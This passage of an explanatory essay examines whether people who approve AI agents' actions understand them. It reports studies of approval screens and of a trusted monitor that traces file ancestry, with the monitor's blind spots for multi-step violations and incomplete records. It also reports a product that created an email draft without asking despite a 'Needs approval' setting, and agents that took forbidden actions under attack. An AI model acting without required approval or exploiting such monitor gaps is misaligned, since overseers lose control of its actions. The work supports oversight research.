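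The format of the questions matters as well. Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words. One reason is that people can guess from a list. Suppose a share $k$ of approvers know the answer and the others choose evenly among $m$ options. The share who answer correctly is then

$$p=k+\frac{1-k}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{mp-1}{m-1}.$$

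If the options are "totals" and "raw rows" and 90 percent of approvers choose correctly, only 80 percent know the answer, assuming the rest guess at random. This correction is rough because people who don't know may share a misconception. In the first of the consent-form experiments, the correct answer was that a computer would assign treatments at random, but about 23 percent of people thought a doctor would choose each patient's treatment and 9 percent thought a family member would.

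Finally, a test can create the knowledge it is supposed to measure. An approver who has to say whether report.csv holds totals or raw rows will probably check. This is desirable if the test is a condition of approval, but the results don't show what the approver would have known without the test. To measure what approvers ordinarily know, an organisation should question them just after they decide, about requests it selects at random.

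### Four displays for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues ran such a test with AI agents. They compared an approval screen they had designed, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, with three others. Their 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, 20 for each screen. Each participant decided on 12 requests about email, documents or purchasing. Six of the requests were legitimate and six broke the user's restrictions.

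- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the above, plus details such as the file and recipient.
- **Chronological log:** the above, plus the user's original restriction and every recorded event in order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, with the relevant history and the pending action combined in one statement above the buttons.

In the invoice case, the ledger shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The approver still has to notice that sending it breaks the restriction.

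| | Conventional prompt | Exact action | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Share of approved requests that were legitimate | 62.5% | 67.5% | 72.9% | 78.0% |

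Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Violations approved fell by 22.5 points from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the ledger. Participants found both the log and the ledger much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The comparison between the log and the ledger matters most for the knowledge requirement because both contain the same facts. By the formal definition, someone looking at either screen knows the same things, so any difference in results comes from how easily people can find and combine those facts. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced approved violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true effect with 95 percent probability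 under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the study doesn't establish that the ledger prevents more violations.

The comprehension results are similarly uncertain. The ledger's estimated advantage was 5.1 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 32.5 and 24.2 percent would take about 460 independent decisions on violations per screen. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per screen, and these weren't independent because each person made six of them.

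The ledger gave no advantage on violations that depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several intermediate files.

Even if the ledger's advantage is real, its users fell far short of the requirement in the previous section. That requirement assumes that good and bad requests are equally common, as they were in this study. By Zamir and Moses's theorem, the last row of the table is then how confident participants could justifiably be, on average, that a request was legitimate when they approved it, given the information they had. For ledger users this was 78 percent, well below the 99 percent required when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

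The study doesn't show how approvers behave when violations are rare. On average, half the requests its participants saw involved a violation. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

### How the monitor finds consequences

The ledger's statements come from a trusted monitor. Before a consequential action, it works as follows:

1. **Record events.** The monitor stores each operation the agent actually performed, with its details, the files or other resources involved and the observed effects.
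2. **Track ancestry.** It keeps a graph of which files came from which others, who received copies and who has access. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used to make it.
3. **Predict the effect.** It works out what the pending action would do given this history, such as sending the auditor a file derived from raw invoice rows.
4. **Give a verdict.** If the relevant history is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". Otherwise, it is "violation" if the predicted effect breaks the user's restrictions and "allowed" if it doesn't.

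In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for the ancestry of file $z$, a file $z'$ made from $z_1,\dots,z_k$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(z')\supseteq\mathcal{L}(z_1)\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

This rule keeps every sensitive source in the record. The sources alone don't show whether the file contains totals or raw rows, so the monitor also has to check how the agent derived it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 legitimate actions. It flagged 107 violations (89.2 percent), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Of the legitimate actions, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. It caught 95.0 percent of violations that were visible in the action itself, but only 86.2 percent of those that depended on earlier steps. The test cases were five scripted variants each of 24 templates, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

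The monitor's errors also limit what even a perfectly attentive approver could learn from its verdicts. It returned "allowed" for 113 legitimate actions and 7 violations, so if legitimate actions and violations are equally common, an "allowed" verdict justifies a degree of belief of only 94.2 percent that the action is legitimate.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. This was tested with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as agents. Without blocking, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. When the monitor blocked every action with a verdict of "violation" or "unknown", these figures fell to 6 and 7. Blocking also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agents completed, from 104 and 110 of 120 to 100 and 106.

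The monitor needed the ancestry graph, the user's restriction and a complete record. Without the graph's links between files, it caught only 60.0 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the restriction, it caught 37.5 percent and raised three times as many false alarms. When part of the record was missing, it caught 63.8 percent of these violations, and the agent completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks because the monitor blocked every "unknown".

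The system must tie each approval to the exact action the approver reviewed, because knowing about that action gives no protection if a different one runs.

### Clearer screens and false confidence

A screen that is easier to use can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart contained only two.

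The researchers then designed a screen that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. A green tick marks each requirement that the agent has supposedly met. Another 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using this screen for half the tasks and an ordinary log for the others.

| | Ordinary log | New screen | Standardised difference |
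|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

With so few participants, all three estimates are imprecise. The intervals for accuracy and time include zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Still, the result is worrying because an approver who is confidently wrong has little reason to check further.

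In the ledger study, by contrast, participants' stated confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, possibly because the ledger describes an effect and leaves the approver to judge it, whereas a green tick supplies the judgment. The ticks also reflected the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent mistakenly concluded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a tick. Hossain and colleagues didn't test how people react when the ledger itself is wrong, but recommend doing so.

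### Who approves in practice

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial products in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, Claude Cowork, Codex and ChatGPT's agent mode. Most of them often asked users for permission. When they didn't ask, they tended to rely on automated checks that users could barely see or control.

In one case, a user had set a tool to "Needs approval" in Claude, but Claude created an email draft without asking and later explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Despite the setting, no human approver knew about that action. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser. The products may have changed since, and Michael and Roesner could observe only their behaviour, not their internal workings.

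People who do review an agent's work also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This resembles approving report.csv because its name and recipient look right. Relying on tests often works, but it misses mistakes that the tests don't cover.

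### Are knowledge tests worth the trouble?

Critics can object that testing approvers slows work and that people soon learn to give the expected answers without thinking. Explaining back did add an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to hospital conversations that lasted 3 minutes 11 seconds. Reading the ledger took a median of 17 seconds longer than reading a conventional prompt, or about 28 minutes for every 100 requests, even without a quiz. The extra time may help explain why only 17.0 percent of hospital trainees in a survey cited in the review of teach-back in surgery routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans. In medical research, proof of comprehension is "not required and rarely obtained", according to *Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013).

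The worry about routine answers is also plausible. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by permission prompts granted too much, and a quiz on every request would add more prompts. If the correct answer is nearly always "totals", approvers will learn to select "totals" without looking. The evidence in favour of tests doesn't show how well they work after hundreds of uses, because patients usually consent to a trial once, and Hossain and colleagues' participants made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes.

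One reply is that people should see fewer requests. A monitor can settle the clear cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person those it marks "unknown", with an explanation of what is missing. In their test, a person would have seen 8 of 240 requests, few enough to study each one and explain it back. But the seven violations the monitor missed would have gone ahead without human review. Granting broad permission in advance would also reduce the number of requests, but Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for a separate authorisation decision each time an agent uses a tool. Software can make most of those decisions without interrupting anyone.

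A designer could make routine answers less useful by asking approvers to say in their own words what a file contains and whether the user allows that. An organisation could also occasionally insert a harmless test request that breaks the user's restriction, then count how many approvers catch it. This measures whether approvers notice violations without adding a question to every request, although they may become more careful if they know about the tests.

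Supporters of testing can also cite Nishimura and colleagues, who found little sign that helping people understand a trial made them less satisfied or less likely to join. The one exception for enrolment was a trial in which doctors disclosed everything. Losing some approvals may even be a benefit, if the people who drop out would otherwise have approved only because they didn't understand.

The objection therefore applies to giving every approver the same quiz on every request, but not to all testing. A demanding test makes sense before a few serious actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending confidential data outside the company. For routine requests, random checks can show whether the screen and the workload let approvers learn the facts. These checks can't show that any particular approver knew the facts, so an organisation that needs this assurance for each approval has to test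 each one and accept the delay.
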